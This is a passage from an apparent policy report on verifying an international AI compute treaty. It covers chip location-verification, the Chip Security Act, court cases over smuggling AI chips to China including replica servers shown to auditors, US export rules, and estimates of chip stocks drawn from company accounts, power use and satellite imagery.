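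Nvidia says the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is less than 1% of the roughly 11 million AI chips that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers sold from 2022 to 2024, and they have sold many more since. After the announcement, Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) noted that nobody outside the company knew when the duty would begin, which generations of chip it covered or what would happen to a company that refused. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no stated penalty. Nvidia did not explain exactly how it would establish location during an audit.

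### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, after reports of large-scale chip smuggling to China. The bill's original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" at the time, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Exporters would also have to tell the department if they had reason to think that chips had been diverted.

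The bill never required delay-based checks. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee accepted several alternatives, including periodic audits at the customer's site and certification by an American company that it still controlled all its chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. A June 2026 amendment, also published by the House Rules Committee (2026), called for an assessment of possible mechanisms, their costs and incentives for companies to adopt them.

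By 4 December 2026, the bill was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In that version, the Commerce Department would require exported chips to have either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring that could prevent diversion, so an exporter might comply without timing signals to check where its chips are.

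The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) estimated that the Commerce Department would need ten more staff under the bill, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That figure doesn't include chip companies' costs.

The companies have mainly objected that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argued that location technologies can be brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale. Critics of the 180-day deadline pointed out that major chip design changes usually take two to three years.

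Supporters reply that the chips need no redesign. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation showed the necessary key was already in its processors, and IAPS thought a rollout might take as little as six months. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors in the House, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an *MIT Technology Review* report, Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

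The claim that tracking is infeasible is hard to defend after the November announcement, because the association's best-known member now requires some customers to install tracking software. The complaint that tracking is untested is easier to defend. Coverage of 100,000 chips shows that the software runs, but not how often it would catch a diversion. A treaty verifier would also need to know how the check performs against a government determined to defeat it, and neither the H100 demonstration nor the rented-chip trial tested that.

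### China's suspicion of backdoors

China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors, giving the United States hidden access to secure systems. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any. The company also has commercial reasons to worry about the suspicion. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal, in an article the Hindustan Times republished as *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, that mandatory tracking would put off foreign buyers, and trade groups warned that Chinese competitors would gain.

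The bill's supporters answer that a location check needs no such access. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or other mechanism that impairs a chip. The group adds that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are.

The first answer is sound for the basic exchange, which shows that a certain chip is running and roughly how far it is from the landmark, and doesn't require reading the chip's memory. But Fleet Intelligence collects much more than that and sends it to an American company. A promise that the company holds the data is unlikely to reassure China, because the US government could order the company to hand it over. China could read the program's published code, but it would still have to trust the lower-level software inside the chip.

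A treaty could reduce the problem by separating the check from the manufacturer. Each side could run its own landmarks and time the same chips, so neither would have to trust the other's measurements. The landmarks would need secure sites close to the other side's data centres, perhaps at embassies. This arrangement is an inference, and it would not settle who controls the chip's key. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting a secure processor that both sides trust beside the AI chip, and enclosing the two so that an attempt to extract the key would, for example, destroy the chip. China might then accept a processor it had helped to design, although a device that can destroy an expensive chip would also raise suspicion.

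The United States would have the same difficulty with Chinese chips. If Huawei creates the keys for its own processors, the Chinese government could order it to keep copies, which could be used to impersonate a chip without breaking into it. The verifier would have to supervise the creation of keys at the factory, where it would also count wafers.

### Chips that cannot answer

Remote checks cover only a chip that has a usable key, is running and can reach a landmark. Many of the older chips, which are also the ones missing from any register, lack a usable key. When Nvidia first described its Fleet Intelligence software, it was exploring support for its Ampere generation, which dates from 2020, but the released version supports only Hopper and later generations. Chips from Google, AMD and Huawei would need their own systems. Hardware fingerprints might extend checks to some old chips without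 keys, but someone would first have to find each chip to record its fingerprint.

Chips that are still packed for shipping can't respond to location checks either. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method would miss any diversion between export and installation, so seals and delivery records would still have to cover the journey. Some finished data centres, especially military ones, are also deliberately cut off from outside networks. The CAIS Action Fund says the bill provides for on-site audits of these. Under a treaty, offline sites would need regular inspections, and remote checks would be much less useful if a state declared many of its sites offline.

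A determined state might also extract keys from chips it holds. To impersonate the 7,900 H100s in the earlier example, it would need 7,900 separate keys, unless it found an easy method that worked on all the chips. The natural defence is to examine sampled chips for physical damage, as Shavit proposes, which is another reason to keep some inspections. Avellar and Grunewald would also compare the answers with the chip register, so that an answer from an unexpected direction would stand out.

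### What silence should trigger

A diverted chip will often stop responding to location checks. IAPS's list of chips that officials should treat as suspicious includes those that have never reported their location or have stopped doing so. But chips also stop responding because they break, lose their connection or are in storage. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about nine a week to faults alone. Sending a team to investigate each one would take up nearly all of an inspectorate's time.

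Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay-based checks as the first line of detection and following up anomalies by video or in person. Under a treaty, if a chip didn't respond, the verifier might try again for a few hours from more than one landmark. If it still didn't respond, the operator would have two days to explain and to show the chip on live video, in its rack or on the repair bench. If the operator couldn't produce it, an inspector would visit. The chip would count towards the state's running total of unaccounted-for chips until somebody had seen it. These time limits are only illustrative.

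The pattern of failures should affect how quickly the verifier sends someone to the site. Faults would cause nine chips scattered across a large data centre to stop responding in a week, but not nine hundred in one room, or nine hundred on the day after an inspection. If a whole site stops responding at once, the most likely cause is a cut cable, which the verifier can check by trying to reach other equipment there. It should still send someone if the outage lasts, since a state could cut its own cable to gain time to move chips.

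Remote checks could also help inspectors find a diverted chip with far fewer inspections. Suppose that 50,000 chips out of 10 million are silent at any moment, and that 7,900 of those have been diverted. To have a 90% chance of picking a diverted chip, inspectors would need to inspect about 2,900 chips drawn at random from the whole register, but only 14 drawn from the silent ones. With an M of 80 diverted chips, the number falls from 288,000 to about 1,400. This works only if diverted chips go silent. A chip at a secret site near its declared building could still answer within the expected time, so the verifier would also have to keep inspecting some of the chips that answer.

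Another option, described by IAPS, is to make chips slow down or stop working if nobody can verify their location. A chip that stopped reporting would then be much less useful to a secret project. The Chip Security Act would only locate chips, as Infobae noted, but Foster has said he will propose a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to confirm its licence before connecting. Under a treaty, whoever controlled the landmarks or issued the licences could then shut down another country's data centres, by mistake or on purpose. China already suspects that Nvidia's milder system gives the United States that kind of access, and the United States would hardly accept China having such power over American data centres.

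## Smuggling cases: how diverted chips came to light

The US effort to keep AI chips out of China is the closest thing to a real test of tracking chips after sale. Since October 2022, anyone sending the most powerful AI chips to China, or servers that contain them, has needed a licence from the US Commerce Department. The rule applies even after a chip has been sold abroad, so a Singapore company that bought H100s legally would still need a licence to send them on to Shanghai. The US has since allowed limited shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China under licence, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The cases below concern chips that prosecutors or investigators think were sent to China without a licence.

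Once a chip has reached a permitted country, the controls require much less than a treaty would, and they create no chip register. Exporters declare what they are shipping and where, and as of March 2026 they could send AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a licence, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. After delivery, officers from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may visit the buyer and ask to see the goods. BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2025, and Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote in a CNAS report that year that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. By comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

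### The pallets in New Jersey

In October 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. At roughly $31,000 per H100, the price implied by MIRI's draft treaty, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, nearly two-thirds of the 7,900 needed to exceed a cap of 10^26 operations within a year.

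Hsu and his company admitted what they did by pleading guilty, but the charges the department also announced against two other men were only allegations at that point. Fox (2025), a Commerce Department agent, wrote an affidavit supporting one of those charges. The affidavit, in *Criminal Complaint*, dated the wider conspiracy from November 2023, eighteen months before agents found the chips they eventually detained.

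Agents already investigating the network made their breakthrough on 10 May 2025, when they interviewed a representative of an American logistics company and learned that 14 pallets of goods were in its New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way. An undercover agent visited two days later and saw two men covering up Nvidia's labels. BIS then detained more than $30 million worth of chips and other equipment.

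Some of the evidence had been in government files for weeks. When agents searched the customs system in May, they found export filings in which a New York shipping company had been declaring its cargo as ordinary electronic parts since March. A false declaration is hard to tell from a true one until someone has a reason to inspect the cargo. An end-use check could not have found these pallets either, because agents stopped them before they left the United States.

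The people expecting the goods thought the undercover agent had stolen them. By Fox's account, they offered him $1 million to return them, and sent six people to check first that everything was there. The six opened the boxes and compared the contents with a list of 179 items, including 91 circuit boards for H200s. The check took less than a day and covered about 730 H200s, if each board carried the usual eight chips. This is further evidence that Shavit's guess of 1,000 chips a year per inspector is low, although the six were counting boards they had reason to believe were genuine.

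### Super Micro and the replica servers

A much larger case followed in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three men associated with the Californian server maker Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

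At $31,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s, and the $510 million about 16,000. The real number of chips was probably lower, because some of the servers held Nvidia's B200, which is faster and more expensive. Even so, if the charge is true, enough computing power to break the cap twice over crossed the border in less than a month.

The first doubts came from Super Micro's compliance staff, who put shipments on hold and started audits as the buyer's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Prosecutors also say that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that the buyer would seem to have enough data-centre space for its orders.

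The audits matter most for a treaty. Prosecutors allege that the men filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas while the real servers were on their way to China. The men allegedly set some out for a company audit in August 2025 and reused some of those for a Commerce Department inspection, which the indictment places in December. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reported from the indictment that one auditor was off-site, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for, and received photographs and videos of the replicas. When it announced the charges, the Justice Department did not say whether the replicas had passed either inspection. It published surveillance images of two men preparing them.

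Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracy to break export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a diversion took place, but the allegations against Liaw and Chang are still unproven.

Super Micro is not a defendant. On the day the charges became public, the company announced that it had put the two employees on leave and dropped the contractor (Supermicro, 2026). It said that the alleged conduct broke its rules, and in August it said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. In November, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that the company had given only limited cooperation to Singapore's separate investigation. The company replied that it had been responsive,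 according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

Nearly two years passed between the first alleged sales and the charges, though the company's staff had been suspicious for part of that time. The audits should have shortened the delay, but an audit is weak if the people under suspicion can influence who carries it out and what the auditor sees. Labels and serial numbers also prove little unless somebody confirms that the machine works.

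### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres, denies sending any to China. The United States, Singapore and Malaysia were all investigating it in November 2026, and none had announced a finding that it diverted chips. Estimates of its total chip purchases, whether or not any were diverted, have grown. In October 2025, Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* cited a New York Times figure of about $2 billion. A year later, The Tech Portal reported more than $4.8 billion over two years, which would buy roughly 150,000 H100s.

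American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, the year after the company started, after their monitoring for possible diversion flagged suspicious activity, according to a joint statement covered in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. In the year before that, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, according to trade records that the New York Times cited. At least five months passed between the start of the investigation and the halt in sales, and chips kept arriving during that time.

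Megaspeed claimed in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all conducted on-site inspections or reviews in the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. The Business Times asked the ministry which sites it had checked and what it had found, but had received no reply when it published *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. Three days later, the ministry announced that it was investigating Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, and that Speedmatrix had "never been cleared" of wrongdoing, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister, meanwhile, said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country.

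Nvidia's own review in December 2025 also found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

A visit that finds no missing chips is hard to interpret unless we know how many chips the inspectors expected to find and how many they examined. Suppose Megaspeed did own 150,000 chips, and an inspector checked 100 of them at random and found that each was genuine. By the formula in the sampling section, the inspector would have had a 90% chance of noticing if about 3,400 chips were missing, but only about a 49% chance if 1,000 were missing. If the company chose which rooms to show, the visit would be even weaker evidence that no chips were missing.

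On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that the company did not disclose how many it owned. Outsiders therefore had to start by asking the company under suspicion for that number. Under a chip register, the verifier would already have had it, and the inventory would have been a routine check.

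### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is mostly press reports and court cases, so the estimate depends more on a judgement about how much smuggling went unreported than on any recorded case.

The smuggling allegations collected by Epoch AI, which go up to the end of 2025, add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. As an estimate of all smuggling, this figure would be too high if many of the allegations are false and too low if much of the smuggling went unnoticed. Scher and colleagues, in MIRI's draft, thought that between 100,000 and a million H100s had probably reached China.

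The three figures are compatible, although one covers a single year and the others cover several. They probably rest on many of the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Estimates of China's total computing power also need care, because Chinese firms can rent chips abroad without smuggling any. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects such remote access to make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

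Diverted chips could be a small share of sales and still be far more than a treaty could tolerate. Nvidia maintains that known diversion is insignificant, which is defensible as a share of sales, since 300,000 H100-equivalents would be about 2% of the 15 million that Epoch AI estimates manufacturers had sold. But that many chips would be 38 times the number needed to break a cap of 10^26 operations within a year. Even 10,000 chips, the bottom of the CNAS range, would be enough.

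Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that the company has also argued that smuggled servers tend not to last, because they get no official support or software updates. That might deter a business that wants to rent out its servers for years. It is less of an obstacle to a government that needs them for one training run lasting months and could assign its own engineers to maintain them.

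### Why the cases give no detection rate

By November 2026, US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to the two departments' joint statement on Megaspeed. The known cases don't show what share of diverted chips came to light, because nobody knows how many were diverted. Assuming all the allegations that Epoch AI collected are true, outsiders had noticed about 86% of the smuggled chips if the total by the end of 2025 was 350,000 H100-equivalents, and 30% if it was a million.

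A rise in cases doesn't show that detection is improving either, because prosecutors may be looking harder or there may be more smuggling to find. Charges also come after a delay. A count at the end of 2025 would have missed the Super Micro charges, although the alleged sales had already taken place.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. A buyer who spends $2.5 billion is more likely to attract attention from compliance staff than one who buys twenty servers. In a separate case, Singapore has charged a man and two companies over 917 servers, which they allegedly bought in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. The orders averaged 22 servers, and no single one would have stood out. But if each server held eight chips, the total was about 7,300, close to the number needed to break the cap.

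Comparing independent lists of known smuggling networks might help estimate how many exist. Suppose that prosecutors know of 20 networks, journalists know of 30, and 12 are on both lists. The journalists have found 60% of the prosecutors' networks. If they have found the same share of all networks, there are 50 in total. But journalists read court filings and prosecutors read newspapers, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. The method would also miss networks that hide well from both groups.

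Tracking a random sample of shipments would give a better estimate of how many chips are diverted. The United States has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch diversion. If officials put them in 500 shipments chosen at random and 10 ended up in China, they could infer that smugglers were diverting about 2% of shipments, and probably between 1% and 4%. They would learn little about the total by tracking only shipments that already looked suspicious, though the results would help them make arrests. A treaty verifier could also test its inspectors by arranging for a cooperative data centre to remove some chips without warning them, and timing how long they took to notice.

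### The limits on shipments to Southeast Asia

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule meant to close some of the gaps that these cases had exposed. The rule, due to take effect three days later, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The department thinks these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

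The licence requirement lets officials ask who will use the chips, and where, before the chips leave. Previously, a seller could ship to Malaysia and officials might ask questions afterwards. The change should make it harder to buy through a company that exists mainly to pass servers on, though a licence application can contain the same kind of false documents that allegedly deceived Super Micro's staff. The rule also doesn't require anyone to keep proving where the chips are. The Chip Security Act would add some form of that requirement for exported chips.

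Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. The export controls did not cover this, because no chip had crossed a border. The second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 chips. Linked data centres that share work count together towards the threshold, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

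This part can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre later begins renting out more than the permitted amount, its operator must get authorisation. Operators that already exceed that amount must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect or face export restrictions. This is a useful precedent for a treaty because governments usually control a chip at the moment of export, while here the United States claims authority over what a foreign owner does with it years later. But BIS would have to learn that the use had changed. It expects exporters to keep records of the checks that data centres make on their customers' ownership, so the system depends on private firms making the right checks and customers answering honestly.

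Other governments may not accept such authority for long. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. Malaysia has moved towards counting chips itself. It has required permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, and its trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and their power use. The two disclosures could be checked against each other. If a data centre reported importing 10,000 chips but used too little electricity to run them, the chips would probably be somewhere else.

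### From smugglers to states

A treaty would correct several of the weaknesses in these cases. Inspectors would have a chip register to check their counts against, the right to visit, and many more staff than BIS has in Southeast Asia. The inspectorate would choose who carries out each inspection, so nobody could arrange for a friendly inspector. Replicas would be much less effective if inspectors picked which servers to check and relied on attestation and factory seals instead of labels.

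Slow enforcement would still be a problem. If the Super Micro servers had held 80,000 H100s, those chips could have finished a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. The men allegedly diverted the servers over about two years, so the run could have started well before the last delivery and ended long before the charges. In all three cases, people had grounds for suspicion months before the chips stopped moving. Prosecutors need time to build a case that will survive in court, so a verifier would need the power to freeze deliveries on much weaker evidence, as Nvidia did when it stopped selling to Megaspeed despite finding no proof of diversion.

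The start date of an agreement would need similar care, because states could buy and hide chips before the first inventory. About a fifth of the Super Micro shipments by value went out in the few weeks before 13 May 2025, when the United States was due to start requiring licences for exports to Southeast Asia. It later scrapped that rule, but in January Liaw had allegedly urged the buyer to speed up orders before it took effect. States negotiating a chip count would have the same reason to buy early, and they would have far more money to spend.

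The largest difference is that smugglers are private people evading a foreign government, while the violator of an agreement could be a state. The evidence against the smugglers came from sources they did not control: an American logistics company, Super Micro's compliance staff, export filings and bank transfers. If a state took chips from its own data centres, it would have authority over the warehouse, the carrier and the customs office. Foreign agents could not walk in undercover, and an employee who talked to inspectors would risk much more than a job. Smugglers also need to find buyers and collect payment, which leaves a money trail for investigators, whereas a government could order a company to hand over chips without paying for them.

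However, a state could not control records held abroad. Nvidia, TSMC and the server makers know what they sold to whom, so a government hiding imported chips would have to explain a gap between its register and foreign invoices. China could avoid this by using Huawei chips made by SMIC, because all of the paperwork would be Chinese. The smuggling cases are therefore a better guide to how a verifier might catch the diversion of imported chips than of domestic ones. They are also of little help in understanding how the United States might violate the agreement, since most of the world's AI chips are American designs and the biggest buyers could divert them without smuggling.

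Finally, evidence of smuggling only helps if someone acts on it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four government agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. President Trump described the disagreement as one between people who wanted to be friendly with China and people who wanted a blow-up. One government couldn't agree on what to do about one company, so a council on which the US and China both have a veto would find it even harder to act against either of them.

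## Outside estimates: counting chips and finding undeclared data centres

A verifier with no inspectors in a country can still estimate how many AI chips the country has and look for buildings that might hold undeclared ones. Both methods are much less exact than a count, but they can detect chips that were never registered, which sampling can't.

### Turning company accounts into chip counts

Epoch AI estimates chip sales mainly from what chip companies tell their shareholders. For Nvidia, it takes each quarter's revenue from AI hardware, splits it among chip models using executives' comments, and divides by each model's price. The prices are uncertain, which weakens the estimate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman,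 2025) estimates from the company's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion. That is about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, but only 4.2 million at $30,000.

Chip counts also depend on what is counted as one chip. Huang gave a figure of 6 million for the newer Blackwell generation, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each packaged chip separately. Epoch AI interprets his figure as 3 million packaged chips, and its own model's estimate was about 15% lower. A treaty would have to specify whether it counts packaged chips or the pieces of silicon inside them.

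Google does not publish how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI starts from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom sold $12.2 billion of AI hardware in its 2024 financial year, and custom AI chips made up 65% to 70% of that. Subtracting about $1 billion for Meta leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google. To get a price per chip, Epoch AI estimates what a TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts at 50% to 65%. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at the lower margin and about $2,860 at the higher one, so Google would get 43% more chips for the same money at the lower margin.

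Amazon's own chip count provides a test of these methods. You et al. initially estimated that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. They estimated the number at two large sites that serve the AI company Anthropic, partly from satellite images, and assumed that these sites held about half the total. In February 2026, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The central estimate of 2.5 million was about 1.8 times too high, and the actual number was below the stated range.

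The bank Morgan Stanley had done better a year earlier, when it used the packaging capacity TSMC had set aside to forecast that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be made in 2025. You and colleagues thought this was too low. But the lower end, added to the 300,000 or so that Epoch AI now estimates Amazon received in 2024, matches Amazon's figure. One good forecast is weak evidence, but few companies do this kind of packaging, and a verifier who could see their order books might well make better estimates than analysts who work from revenue.

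Outside estimates are least reliable for companies that publish little. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer listed in Shanghai, reports how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI could work out that about 110,000 of those it sold in 2025 were for data centres. Huawei is not publicly traded, and analysts' estimates of its AI chip output in 2025 run as high as 800,000. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely within China. This fourfold disagreement is a serious problem for a verifier, because most of those chips would not appear in foreign invoices.

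Chips also wear out, usually after three to six years according to You et al., and Epoch AI doesn't subtract the worn-out ones. This hardly matters for now because most of the stock is recent. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old account for only about 6% of all the computing power ever sold, and the real share is lower because sales surged in 2023. The error would grow if sales growth slowed.

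The gap between chips sold and chips running is larger. Epoch AI put total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, but if installation takes three months, only about 16 million were running. The other 4 million would have been in warehouses, on lorries or in half-finished buildings for ordinary commercial reasons. This gap is more than 500 times the M of 7,900 in the earlier example.

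### Who has them

The estimate of 20 million is higher than the 15 million that Epoch AI published in January 2026. If the total grew 2.5-fold during 2026, it would reach 50 million by the end of the year, instead of the 37.5 million assumed in the sampling section. The number of checks needed in that section would then rise by a third.

Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Ownership doesn't show where the chips are, because American companies also build data centres abroad. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the computing power sold since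 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

Smuggling may explain much of the gap between the 5% and 10% figures for China's share, because the 5% figure counts ownership and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, which would raise China's share to about 9%. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the known allegations could account for nearly all the smuggling or less than a fifth of it.

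The table shows how wide some of these ranges are. The last column gives each range's width divided by the M of 7,900.

| H100-equivalents | Central estimate | 90% range | Width of range ÷ M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPUs, end of 2025 | Almost 4 million | 3.1–4.5 million | 177 |
| Smuggled to China through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 166 |
| Huawei chips made in 2025 | 530,000 | 450,000–620,000 | 22 |
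| Owned by CoreWeave, end of 2025 | 852,000 | 811,000–866,000 | 7 |

The estimate for CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has the narrowest range because the company tells investors so much. It disclosed, for example, that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts (MW) of power capacity at the end of 2024, which a secret project would not do.

The estimates are also vague about the owners a verifier would most want to check. Roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips belongs to companies for which Epoch AI has no full breakdown, many of them small cloud firms. Most of the smuggled chips appear to have passed through server assemblers or small cloud firms in Asia.

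### What a small error can hide

One per cent of 10 million chips is 100,000, almost thirteen times the 7,900 needed for a violation. An estimate would have to be accurate to within 0.04% to reveal that 7,900 chips were missing from a stock of 20 million. Epoch AI has most confidence in its Nvidia estimates, but when it compared them with Nvidia's own totals, they were about 7% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell.

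Outside estimates therefore can't detect a diversion of that size, though they can expose a grossly false declaration. Most of Epoch AI's ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so even if the central estimate were exactly right, a state with a million chips could leave a third of them undeclared and still be within the range. Such estimates would still help with the first inventory, when the verifier has no earlier count to compare with and needs to know which declarations to question first.

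### Power and heat

An undeclared data centre needs electricity. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, used about 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts (kW) each. Based on its disclosures, CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 MW in 2024, or 1.47 kW per chip.

The table applies the Colossus figure to sites of different sizes. The number of homes is based on the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that 1.9 gigawatts would supply about 1.5 million American homes. The industrial comparisons assume that making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours and melting a tonne of scrap steel takes about 0.4.

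| Chips | Power | American homes | Similar to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.12 MW | 95 | A small supermarket |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 1,200 | A mid-sized hospital |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 12,000 | A mill melting 330,000 tonnes of scrap steel a year |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 120,000 | A smelter making 95,000 tonnes of aluminium a year |

A site with 100,000 chips would be among the largest users of electricity in most regions, and officials would expect to know what it was for. A 15 MW site would not stand out, because many factories and ordinary data centres use similar amounts of power. Hourly electricity records would help rule out steel mills, whose furnaces switch on and off with each batch, but would not distinguish AI chips from other servers. The inspected state would also control most of these records.

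Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the site has to get rid of. If a 15 MW site did this entirely by evaporating water, it would use about 540 tonnes a day. Otherwise it would need large banks of fans and coolers, which are usually outdoors and visible to satellites. As with power use, the drawback is that a data centre that stores films and email gives off heat too.

This evidence gets weaker as chips become more efficient. OpenAI disclosed using about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW two years later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose over the same period from 103,000 to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The power needed per H100-equivalent therefore fell from about 1.9 kW to 1.1 kW, although the first figure is rough because OpenAI rounded its disclosure. A hidden project with the computing power of 7,900 H100s would have needed about 15 MW in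 2023 and 9 MW in 2025.

A site's power use gives only a rough estimate of how many chips it has. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI in 2025 was 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter either way, even though OpenAI had disclosed its power figures. With an error that large, a declared site of 100,000 chips could contain another 25,000 that wouldn't be detectable from its electricity bill. An inspector who knew which chip models were in the building could make a more precise estimate.

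### What satellites find

Satellite images can show a data centre's construction, cooling equipment and grid connection. Analysts use these to estimate its power and then its number of chips. Epoch AI's estimates for individual data centres generally have an 80% range of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. For Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, Epoch AI combined images with company statements and estimated 714,000 Trainium2 chips in late December 2025, with a 90% range of 500,000 to 1 million. The analysts who overestimated Amazon's total did so mainly because they assumed the wrong share of its chips was at these large sites.

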